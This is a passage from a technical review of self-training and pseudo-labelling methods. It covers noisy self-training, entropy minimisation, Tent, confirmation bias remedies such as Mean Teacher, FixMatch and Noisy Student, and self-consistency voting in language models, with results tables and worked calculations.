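| Sampling | 17.0 | 16.0 |

All four models used dropout in the final training on real pairs, but most of the gain disappeared without dropout in the earlier training. With sampling and no dropout, the model scored 15.5 before the final stage, almost the same as the original 15.6, as the calculation predicts.

Dropout matters because the network produces its labels with all its units active but must reproduce them with some switched off. It can't rely on exactly the same internal signals, so it has to find patterns that still work when some are missing. He and colleagues made the task harder by also deleting, masking and shuffling words in the English input, which raised the score after one round to 19.3. Noisy Student, from the same period, used noise in a similar way for image classifiers.

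Noisy self-training scored 21.4 after up to three rounds, compared with 20.5 for back-translation, an established method that translates real German sentences into English. Noisy self-training also raised the score from 28.3 to 29.3 when 3.9 million real pairs were available. It improved even a very weak English–Nepali system, from 4.8 to 6.5, so poor pseudo-labels were not necessarily harmful.

The researchers then tested the method on news summarization using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a human. The score rose from 30.4 to 34.1 with 100,000 real examples and from 37.9 to 38.6 with 3.8 million.

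To study the effect of the noise, He and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers between 0 and 99, using only 250 sums with correct answers. Ordinary self-training reduced its average error from 7.6 to 6.2, and noisy self-training reduced it to 4.5. The noise made the network give more similar answers to neighbouring sums. A wrong answer surrounded by mostly good ones tended to become more accurate, but in other regions bad answers made their neighbours worse, so this smoothing alone did not guarantee an improvement. It did consistently help the final training on correct sums.

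The noise in this task swapped the two numbers, so it also taught the network that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer, which the researchers knew and had built into the procedure. Their translation experiments included a similar kind of noise, where the model saw a paraphrase of an English sentence but had to reproduce the translation of the original. This worked about as well as scrambling the words. Some label-free rewards now use a related idea, agreement across reworded questions.

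Noise helped little without new sentences. When He and colleagues used only the English side of the original 100,000 pairs, noisy self-training added just 0.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when they used the 3.8 million new sentences. Too much noise also hurt, since it can destroy the meaning of the input. They could find the right amount only by trying several levels and comparing the results on sentences with known translations.

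## Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation in neural networks

Self-training usually alternates between labelling the data and retraining the model. A classifier can also learn from labelled and unlabelled examples at the same time, if its training objective has a term for each. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed such an objective in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). They tested it on logistic regression, a simpler classifier than a neural network, and researchers later applied it to neural networks.

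### Boundaries in sparse regions

Training maximises

C = Σ log p(correct class) − λ Σ H

The first sum covers the labelled examples and rewards the model for giving their known classes a high probability. The second covers the unlabelled examples and penalises predictions with high entropy H. The weight λ controls how much the unlabelled examples count.

Without the entropy term, unlabelled examples would contribute nothing. If the class of an example is unknown, its likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all the classes, which is always 1, so its log-likelihood is always 0. Unlabelled data can therefore help only if the researcher assumes something about how inputs relate to classes.

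Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that classes overlap little, so that most inputs clearly belong to one class. Near a class boundary, a classifier gives similar probabilities to two or more classes, so its predictions have high entropy. Minimising entropy therefore favours boundaries in regions with few inputs, which is known as low-density separation.

The assumption can fail even in very simple data. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −2 and +2. The best boundary is at 0, where the data are only about a quarter as dense as at either mean, so minimising entropy can help keep the boundary there. With means of −1 and +1, as in the earlier example of a machine without a teacher, the classes overlap so much that the data are densest at 0. Minimising entropy alone would push the boundary away from the best position, and only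 the labelled examples would counteract this.

The labelled examples also rule out a trivial solution in which the model confidently assigns every input to the same class. Grandvalet and Bengio added a penalty to keep the model smooth, because a very flexible model could change its predictions abruptly between data points.

The simulations had two classes, with varying overlap between them and varying amounts of data. Averaged over 75 settings, the error rate was 14.9% with the labelled examples alone, 14.1% with entropy minimisation, and 10.4% when every example had a label. The unlabelled examples helped most when the classes overlapped little.

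In another simulation, the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster of data. A rival method that fitted a normal distribution to each cluster got steadily worse as the researchers added unlabelled data. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because the researchers chose λ by cross-validation on held-out labelled examples, and this gave values close to zero. This protection would not be available without labels.

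### Lee's pseudo-labels

In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection, using labels for only a small part of the training set. In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024) write that this was the first use of pseudo-labels with deep learning in computer vision, and that most later methods that combine labelled and unlabelled images build on it.

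The pseudo-label for each unlabelled image is the class to which the network assigns the highest probability. Lee set no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled image received a pseudo-label. Lee recalculated the pseudo-labels at every parameter update, instead of once per round.

The training loss has two parts:

L = average loss on labelled images + α(t) × average loss on pseudo-labelled images

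The weight α(t) depends on the epoch t, the number of passes through the training data. In the basic version it was 0 for the first 100 epochs, so the network initially learned only from real labels. It then rose linearly to 3 at epoch 600 and stayed there.

Lee explained that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled images, while too low a weight wastes the unlabelled ones. He expected increasing the weight slowly to help the network avoid poor solutions, so that its pseudo-labels would end up as close as possible to the true labels. Grandvalet and Bengio had suggested raising λ slowly for the same reason.

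Lee compared three versions of the network, all trained with dropout. The third was also pretrained to reconstruct images from partly masked copies before it was trained on any labels.

| Labelled images | Test error, labels only | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89% | 16.15% | 10.49% |
| 600 | 8.57% | 5.03% | 4.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.59% | 4.30% | 3.46% |
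| 3,000 | 3.72% | 2.80% | 2.69% |

Pseudo-labels reduced the error by about a quarter with 100 labelled images and by about 40% with 600. The relative gain may be smaller with 100 because the pseudo-labels are worse, since a network trained on so few images gets more than a fifth of its predictions wrong. Pretraining helped a lot with 100 labels, but Lee did not report results for pretraining without pseudo-labels, so the table doesn't show how well it works alone.

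The experiments also used more labels than the table shows. Lee chose some of the settings using a separate set of 1,000 labelled images, ten times the size of the smallest training set.

These error rates are now out of date. Kage and colleagues list a 2025 method that uses 4,000 labelled examples and correctly classifies 96.9% of images on CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs.

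### Are the two methods equivalent?

Lee argued that training on pseudo-labels is equivalent to minimising entropy, with α serving the same purpose as λ. Both methods move the predictions towards a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the others. In his experiment with 600 labelled images, pseudo-labels reduced entropy from 0.035 to 0.007 on the unlabelled images and from 0.032 to 0.011 on the test images.

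But the two methods differ in how strongly they push each prediction. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by applying the formula from the "cat", "ball" and "car" example, called a softmax, to its raw scores, or logits. Let p be the probability of the favoured class. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as that class's logit rises:

- For a hard pseudo-label, which treats the favoured class as certain, the loss is −log p and the push is 1 − p.
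- For entropy, the loss is H and the push is p(log p + H).

With natural logarithms, this gives:

| Probability of the favoured class | Push from a pseudo-label | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both methods sharpen the predictions because they always raise the probability of the likelier class. A pseudo-label pushes hardest when the network is almost undecided, where entropy minimisation has almost no effect. Entropy minimisation pushes hardest when that probability is about 0.82, and it pushes harder than a pseudo-label above about 0.78.

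The difference matters when predictions are wrong. A calibrated network is wrong 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, and pseudo-labels strongly reinforce these uncertain predictions. Entropy minimisation gives more weight to confident mistakes. Either method can cause confirmation bias, in which the model grows more confident in its wrong predictions because it trains on them.

When a calibrated network has a confidence of 0.6, training on true labels would push the logit up by 0.40 in 60% of cases and down by 0.60 in the other 40%, which averages to zero. The pushes from pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation therefore both make the network more confident than the evidence for these examples justifies. If its accuracy improves, it must be because the same parameters also affect other examples.

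The push also depends on whether the labels are hard or soft. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, describe soft pseudo-labels, which keep all of the teacher's probabilities. The push for each class is then the teacher's probability minus the student's. If teacher and student are the same network, the push is zero, as in the earlier calculation for a translation model trained on its own samples. The entropy formula has the same form as training a network on its own soft labels, but minimising entropy changes the labels along with the predictions, so the push does not vanish.

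*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation are equivalent for a linear classifier that updates its pseudo-labels after every step, but only when entropy is replaced with a simpler function, exp(−|t|), where t is the classifier's score. This function has a sharp peak at the decision boundary, whereas entropy has a rounded top. At a probability of 0.6, the gradient with respect to t has a magnitude of 0.67 for the simpler function and 0.10 for entropy. Lee's claim of equivalence therefore holds for the simpler function but not for entropy.

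### Adapting to test images without labels

Grandvalet and Bengio, like Lee, combined unlabelled examples with labelled ones. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the labelled examples and minimised entropy alone, on the same images that the network had to classify. The network had already learned from labelled photographs, but the test images differed from these, for instance because of noise, blur or fog. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a network's more confident predictions tend to be more accurate, even on corrupted images.

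Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals in a standard range. It works through the test images in batches:

1. The network calculates the mean and spread of its internal signals on the new batch, replacing the values from training, and classifies the images.
2. Tent calculates the entropy of these predictions.
3. It adjusts a scale and a shift for each group of signals to reduce the entropy, then moves on to the next batch.

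The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Updating all the parameters never gave better results than leaving the network unchanged. Tent needs batches of images, because with a single image it could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to whichever class was already most likely.

The researchers tested the method on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These are the error rates at the most severe level of corruption:

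| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New normalisation values only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement came from recalculating the normalisation values, which involves neither entropy nor pseudo-labels. Minimising entropy then reduced the error by another 3.0 and 5.3 points. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images in 1,000 classes, the error was 49.9% with recalculated normalisation values alone and 44.0% with Tent.

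Rusak and colleagues later reversed the ranking on datasets of this size with a pseudo-label loss that was designed to tolerate wrong labels and consistently outperformed entropy minimisation. The loss multiplies the usual push on the favoured class's logit by p^q, where p is the probability of that class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With 1,000 classes, p may be only 0.1. An ordinary pseudo-label would then push the logit by 0.9, but with q = 1 the push is 0.09. The new loss therefore puts less emphasis on doubtful cases.

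Tent helped with some changes in the images but not others. When a network trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, Tent lowered the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the data and to 6.5% after 100. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also did not improve accuracy on newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in which the images were not artificially corrupted.

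Chen and colleagues' theory helps explain why the starting point matters. They considered a feature that correlates with the correct class in the training data but not in the new data. If the classifier already separates the classes in the new data fairly well, this feature only adds noise that moves some scores closer to the boundary, so entropy minimisation removes the feature. But if the classifier relies entirely on this feature, entropy minimisation makes the mistake worse by giving the feature more weight, which moves every score away from the boundary and lowers the entropy.

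The certainty-based rewards for language models rest on the same assumption as Tent, as He and colleagues noted in 2026.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Wang and colleagues wrote that Tent could continue for as long as there were test images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, checked this with sequences of 7.5 million images, in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another. They kept the difficulty steady within each sequence, so any decline had to come from the adaptation. The table shows average accuracy for a standard network, ResNet-50:

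| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation values only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent ended up far below a network that had not adapted. EATA, a later method, also minimises entropy but penalises moving parameters away from their original values. It also leaves out images with high entropy, which its developers found could hurt performance, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). EATA still fell below the unadapted network, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%, when Press and colleagues used a different type of network on the medium sequences.

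RDumb filters images as EATA does but simply restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps. It did better than EATA at all three levels, which suggests that the network's short-term learning was useful and that the damage built up later. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval probably varies between datasets. It also finds that performance declines over long runs with newer methods and with other kinds of images, such as artistic renditions of objects.

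In *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues investigated why the decline happens. They ran Tent for 50,000 updates on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. Accuracy first rose and then fell, and the turning point varied with the images.

To test whether the rise came from the network building on its correct predictions, the researchers removed every image that the network had initially classified correctly, 45% of the total, and adapted the network to the rest. Accuracy on a separate set of images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 points even when they kept only the images whose true class was not among the network's top ten guesses. The gain therefore did not depend on correct pseudo-labels for the images used in the adaptation.

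The researchers looked instead at embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents images internally. In both phases, entropy minimisation drew the embeddings into tighter, more clearly separated clusters in more than 98% of cases. While accuracy was rising, the clusters stayed close to the average embeddings of the original training classes. Later they drifted away, and larger drifts went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79).

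This explanation fits the way Tent works. The final layer, which assigns classes to embeddings, stays fixed, so the network can reduce entropy only by moving the embeddings. Tighter clusters near the training classes are easier to classify correctly. But minimising entropy doesn't keep a cluster near the right class, and an embedding far from all the training data can still produce a confident prediction. The self-correcting character reader had a similar weakness, because its references could drift from "c" to "e". However, its scanned images stayed the same, whereas Tent changes how the images are represented.

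The evidence that drift causes the decline is mainly correlational, and the decline does not always occur. Tent showed no loss of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even after 100 million images.

Someone adapting a network without labels can't see the turning point directly, and confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. Across 23 image datasets, an unadapted network's average confidence differed from its true accuracy by a mean of 26 percentage points. Press and colleagues reduced the mean error to 5.75 points by estimating accuracy from the number of predictions that change during 1,000 steps of adaptation, giving more weight to those that were confident at the start. Few predictions change if the images already form clear clusters. But the researchers needed labelled images to convert the weighted count into an accuracy, and the estimate describes the network before adaptation,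 so it does not show when to stop adapting.

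## Confirmation bias in image classifiers and the methods against it

Confirmation bias makes a classifier's mistakes harder to undo the longer it trains on them. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers working on image classifiers named the problem, measured it and found several ways to reduce it.

### One wrongly classified image

Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs is given a photograph of a dog and assigns "cat" a probability of 0.55, so the pseudo-label is "cat". With two classes, this probability is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit, here 0.20. Assume for simplicity that training changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1. The first update raises the "cat" logit by 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and lowers the "dog" logit by the same amount. The gap grows to 1.10, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.75.

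The last column of the table shows what would happen if the next update used the correct label instead:

| Updates on the label "cat" | Probability of "cat" | After one update on the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

At the start, one correct label would easily fix the mistake. After three updates on the wrong label, it would not be enough.

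Training never uses the correct label for this photograph, so any correction must come from other images, which can affect it because training changes parameters that all images share. Suppose each change to one image's logits carries over to similar images at 80% strength, and the batch includes two similar photographs of dogs, both correctly classified with a probability of 0.6. Each raises its own "dog" logit by 0.40 and the misclassified photograph's by 0.32. Their combined push of 0.64 outweighs the photograph's own push of 0.45 towards "cat", so the probability of "cat" falls to 0.46 and the next pseudo-label is correct.

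With only one such neighbour, the mistake would grow. If the two neighbours were wrong and the first photograph right, the same arithmetic would spread their error to the first photograph. The outcome depends on which images the network treats as similar, and it may treat a dog on a sofa as more similar to cats on sofas than to other dogs.

### Naming and measuring the problem

In psychology, confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, applied the term to networks that produce their own training targets. They warned that if these targets are given too much weight, agreeing with them matters more than fitting the real labels, and the network stops learning anything new.

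In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues added that a model resists change as it grows more confident in its wrong predictions. They tested remedies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using labels for only some of the images.

Their basic method already used soft pseudo-labels. They wrote that soft labels worked better than hard ones but gave no figures. The method also included an entropy penalty and a term that discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class. They then added two remedies.

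The first remedy, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels. If a blended image is 70% frog and 30% ship, the target probabilities are 0.7 for "frog" and 0.3 for "ship". These targets discourage extreme probabilities and improve calibration. The second remedy sets a minimum number of labelled images per batch. With 500 labelled images and batches of 100, a batch would otherwise contain about one labelled image, and the pseudo-labels would dominate training.

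The table shows error rates on a validation set:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

Mixup provided most of the gain with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, but with 500 labels the network needed both remedies. A network trained only on the 500 labelled images, with extra augmentation and dropout, had a test error of 43.6%. The setups differ, but the basic method was probably worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. Raising the minimum number of labelled images per batch to 64 increased the error to 19.4%, perhaps because the network saw the same 500 images too often.

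Arazo and colleagues also measured the bias directly, by tracking how concentrated the network's predicted probabilities were on images it misclassified. Their measure is the average of −log p over all the classes. With ten classes, it is 2.3 if they are equally likely and 4.1 if one class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. For wrong predictions, the measure rose sharply during basic pseudo-labelling, and both remedies reduced it. Calculating it requires the true labels, so people who don't have them can't use it to detect the bias.

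How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels, the combination that gave a 13.7% error on a 13-layer network gave 29.5% on another standard design. Adding light dropout and extra augmentation reduced the latter error to 10.9%, but heavier dropout without the extra augmentation gave 30.6%.

### An averaged teacher

Tarvainen and Valpola's own remedy, Mean Teacher, changes the model that supplies the targets. It keeps two copies of the network. The student learns by ordinary training, while the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's:

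teacher = α × previous teacher + (1 − α) × current student

The student learns from the real labels and also tries to match the teacher's probabilities on every image, with different random noise applied to each copy. For most of training α was 0.999, so each step moved the teacher only 0.1% of the way towards the student. A brief mistake by the student therefore hardly affects the targets, but a lasting one does, because after 1,000 steps the teacher has moved about 63% of the way towards a student that doesn't change.

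Tarvainen and Valpola tested Mean Teacher on photographs of house numbers, with 250 labelled images out of 73,257. The error rate was 27.8% with the labelled images alone, 9.7% when one network served as both teacher and student, and 4.4% with Mean Teacher. When every image had a label, both teacher methods had an error rate of 2.5%. Mean Teacher still performed poorly without noise from either augmentation or dropout.

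### A confidence threshold and distorted images

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined a strict filter with a harder task for the network. For each unlabelled image, FixMatch works as follows:

1. Flip or slightly shift the image and classify it.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image.
3. Distort the same image heavily, for example by changing its colours, rotating it and covering a patch, and train the network to predict the pseudo-label from this version.

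In a comparison using 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, Mean Teacher 32.3% and plain pseudo-labelling 49.8%. Later improvements have been small. In the results Kage and colleagues collected for 4,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy is 95.7%, about 1.1 points below that of the best method, which dates from 2025.

The distortion affected accuracy more than the threshold did. In tests on a single set of 250 labels, lowering the threshold to 0.25 let in every image but reduced accuracy only from 95.2% to 93.6%. When the researchers kept the original threshold and replaced the heavy distortion with a flip or shift, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

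The size of the updates helps explain this. If the network is already 95% sure of an image's label, training on the same image gives a gradient of at most 0.05 on the logit, so the network learns little from a correct label. If heavy distortion lowers the probability to 0.4, the gradient is 0.6, and the network has to rely on features that survive the distortion. But the labels must come from the nearly undistorted image. When Sohn and colleagues also took labels from heavily distorted images, training broke down early.

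### Why a threshold can fail

At the same confidence threshold, an overconfident network accepts more wrong labels than a calibrated one. Raising the threshold helps only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

FixMatch showed some of this overconfidence even on CIFAR-10. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, 2.1% of the accepted labels were wrong at the end of training, whereas a well-calibrated network would get at most about 1% wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 reduced the share of wrong labels from 3.5% to 2.1%, but the test error rose slightly, from 4.8% to 5.1%, perhaps because the network had fewer images to learn from.

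Training can also make the filter less reliable. If the network gives an image a wrong label with confidence 0.55, a higher threshold excludes the image at first, but updates on similar images can raise that confidence above the threshold. Training on the wrong label then raises the confidence further, so the filter keeps the image. A threshold on vote share has a similar weakness when a language model's samples agree on a wrong answer.

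Kage and colleagues describe a 2020 method that selects images whose predictions stay stable over time, regardless of confidence. Its developers found that this stability correlated with accuracy, especially late in training, while confidence did not. But stability is also an imperfect guide, because a network can consistently predict the same wrong label.

### A noised student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, returned to separate rounds of labelling and training. They first trained a teacher on ImageNet's labelled photographs, then used it, without noise, to label images from a collection of 300 million. A student at least as large as the teacher trained on both sets, with noise added by distorting the images, applying dropout and randomly skipping layers. The student then became the next teacher.

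The labels stay fixed within a round, so a student's new mistakes cannot affect its own targets. The first teacher also has a full set of real labels, unlike the networks in the experiments with 250 or 500 labels. Xie and colleagues reported that in their early tests on ImageNet, methods in which a network generates its own labels during training worked less well because the network's first predictions are poor.

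Their largest network reached 87.6% accuracy after its first round, 88.1% after its second and 88.4% after its third, compared with 85.5% for the same design trained on labelled images alone. The third round also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each batch, so repetition may not explain all of that round's gain.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the noise from the student's training on pseudo-labelled images:

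| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise on teacher and student | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without noise, the gain disappeared with the smaller set and mostly disappeared with the larger one. The translation experiments of the same year gave a similar result. Adding noise to the teacher reduced the student's accuracy because it made the labels worse.

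### Too few labels and uneven data

All these methods still need a reasonable starting point. With one labelled image per class, FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 49% to 85%, depending mainly on which images the researchers picked. With typical examples of each class, the median accuracy was 78%, but with the most unusual ones the network did no better than guessing.

In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) used a successor to FixMatch to study early training on artificial data that formed two interlocking crescents, one per class. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 real labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected few of its wrong labels. The researchers then supplied better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering, for five epochs at different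 points in training, and found that this helped most at the very beginning.

Uneven data can also cause errors that do not show up on benchmarks like CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally common and fairly distinct. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) built harder versions of the MNIST digits. In one, half the classes had only about a tenth of their usual images, and in another, most of the digits were ambiguous. Confirmation bias reduced accuracy in these settings, and methods that used unlabelled images sometimes did worse than training on the labelled images alone. Labelling more images at random did not solve the problem, but choosing carefully which images to label helped.

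### When a student can correct its teacher

Shared parameters can correct a wrong label if enough similar images have correct ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call two images neighbours if small changes, such as a shift or a slight distortion, can make them meet at the same image. The theorem has three main ingredients:

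- Expansion: in every class, any small set of images must have a much larger set of neighbours. "Small" means no larger than the teacher's highest error rate in any class, which must be below one third. The neighbourhood, including the original set, must be more than three times as large as that set.
- Separation: small changes rarely turn an image into a member of another class. The share of images for which they can is μ.
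- Consistency: training looks for a student that agrees with the teacher's labels and also gives the same answer when an image changes slightly.

The conclusion is that the best student under this training objective satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. If the teacher mislabels 10% of every class, and c is 6 and μ is 0.1%, then the student's error is at most about 4.2%. When c is 3, the first term equals the teacher's error, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

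A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose c is 6, μ is zero, the teacher mislabels 10% of a class and the student is perfectly consistent. If the student repeats the teacher's mistakes on 5% of the class, it must also misclassify the neighbours of those images, which together with the images themselves make up at least 30% of the class. It therefore disagrees with correct labels on at least 20% of the class. A student that classifies every image correctly disagrees with only 10% of the labels, so it fits them better.

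The theorem describes the best possible student, which actual training may not find. Expansion concerns all the images that could occur, since those in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore tested the idea with an image generator, which could produce pictures between the existing ones. Their classifier mislabelled 6.3% of the generated images, and about 20% of images had a mislabelled neighbour. This gives an expansion factor of about 3.2, just above the minimum, but only for the mislabelled images as a whole, not for every smaller set.

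Self-training with a consistency penalty then raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7%. It also corrected 67% of a separate group of mislabelled images that were near correctly classified ones. The new classifier was right more often on images that were closer to their correctly classified neighbours, which is consistent with the theory.

### Applying the conditions to reasoning problems

Consistency is the easiest condition to check in a language model. A researcher can reword a question and see whether the answer changes, without knowing which answer is correct.

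Separation is harder for mathematics problems because small edits often change the answer. For example, replacing "at least 5" with "more than 5" can require a different solution. Some edits, such as changing a character's name, are safe, but after freer rewording someone has to check that the answer is still the same.

Expansion is the hardest condition to check, and it is unclear what should count as a class. Two problems with the answer 12 may have nothing else in common, so a correct answer to one does not help with the other. If a problem's only neighbours are its rewordings, a model that misunderstands the problem may get all of them wrong. That set has no neighbours outside itself, so its expansion factor is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Problems that share a solution method might count as neighbours, but their answers usually differ, so requiring them to have the same answer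 would not work. Checking the limit on the teacher's errors requires gold answers, and on difficult problems a model may well get more than a third wrong.

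## Self-consistency: sampling many answers and taking the vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several answers from a model and returns the most common one, with no extra training. Label-free reinforcement learning relies on the same vote, so it matters how often the winning answer is right and whether its share of the vote can be used to tell when it is wrong.

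### Adding up over rationales

In one of the paper's examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. In one sampled rationale, it subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct rationales to agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones.

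The vote estimates how probable each answer is, whatever the reasoning behind it. A model gives every combination of a rationale r and an answer a some probability P(r, a). The total probability of the answer is the sum over all the rationales that lead to it:

P(a) = Σ P(r, a)

There are far too many possible rationales to add up their probabilities directly. But sampling draws each combination of rationale and answer with the probability the model assigns it, so the share of samples that end in answer a estimates P(a).

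The most probable rationale may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose one rationale has a probability of 0.05 and is the only one that ends in 40, while 300 others, with a probability of 0.001 each, end in 25. The likeliest single text gives 40, but 25 is six times as probable. (Temperature and other sampling settings change these probabilities, and the vote estimates the changed ones.)

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole response. They compared the versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using PaLM-540B:

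| How the votes count | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally | 74.4% |
| By probability, adjusted for length | 74.1% |
| By probability, unadjusted | 59.9% |
| By average adjusted probability per answer | 22.1% |

The length adjustment made the weights nearly equal, so it hardly changed the result. Unadjusted weights probably did worse because sampling already favours probable responses, and multiplying by the probability counts it twice. They also penalise long rationales. The last version divides each answer's total weight by its number of samples. This cancels the effect of the vote count and loses most of the accuracy.

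### The 2022 results

The researchers drew 40 responses per question and averaged the results over ten runs. For arithmetic, their prompts contained eight worked examples that people had written. A small program then read the number after "The answer is" in each response. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% |
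| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The previous best result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task and combined with a separately trained verifier. Voting required no fine-tuning or verifier. It also helped without the worked examples, raising PaLM-540B's accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%.

Voting helped less on some other tasks. PaLM-540B gained 1.7 points on a test of common sense, from 79.0% to 80.7%. UL2-20B scored 0.0% with or without voting when asked to join the last letters of four words, because a vote cannot select an answer that the model almost never produces.

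The samples also need to differ from one another. With LaMDA-137B, a vote over 40 greedy answers, each produced with the worked examples in a different order, scored 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled responses to a single prompt.

Accuracy kept rising up to 40 samples, the most Wang and colleagues tried, but it levelled off quickly in most cases. They suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which provide most of the gain with much less compute.

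Voting has less room to improve the accuracy of newer models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested four open reasoning models on MATH-500. They averaged about 95% accuracy with one sample, and voting over eight samples added about one percentage point.

### When a vote helps

More samples make the vote more likely to settle on the model's most probable answer. This helps if that answer is correct and hurts if it is wrong. Consider two invented questions:

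- Question A: the correct answer has a probability of 0.40, and three wrong answers have 0.20 each.
- Question B: the correct answer has a probability of 0.35, and two wrong answers have 0.45 and 0.20.

If the samples are independent and a random draw settles ties, the vote is right this often:

| Samples | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 5 | 51% | 34% | 43% |
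| 40 | 90% | 24% | 57% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 6% | 53% |

On question A, most individual samples are wrong, but the vote still succeeds because the errors are split three ways. On question B, accuracy falls slowly towards zero because the wrong answer leads by only 0.10.

The average of the two rises at first, because question A improves faster than question B gets worse, and then falls. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern in real tests and attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

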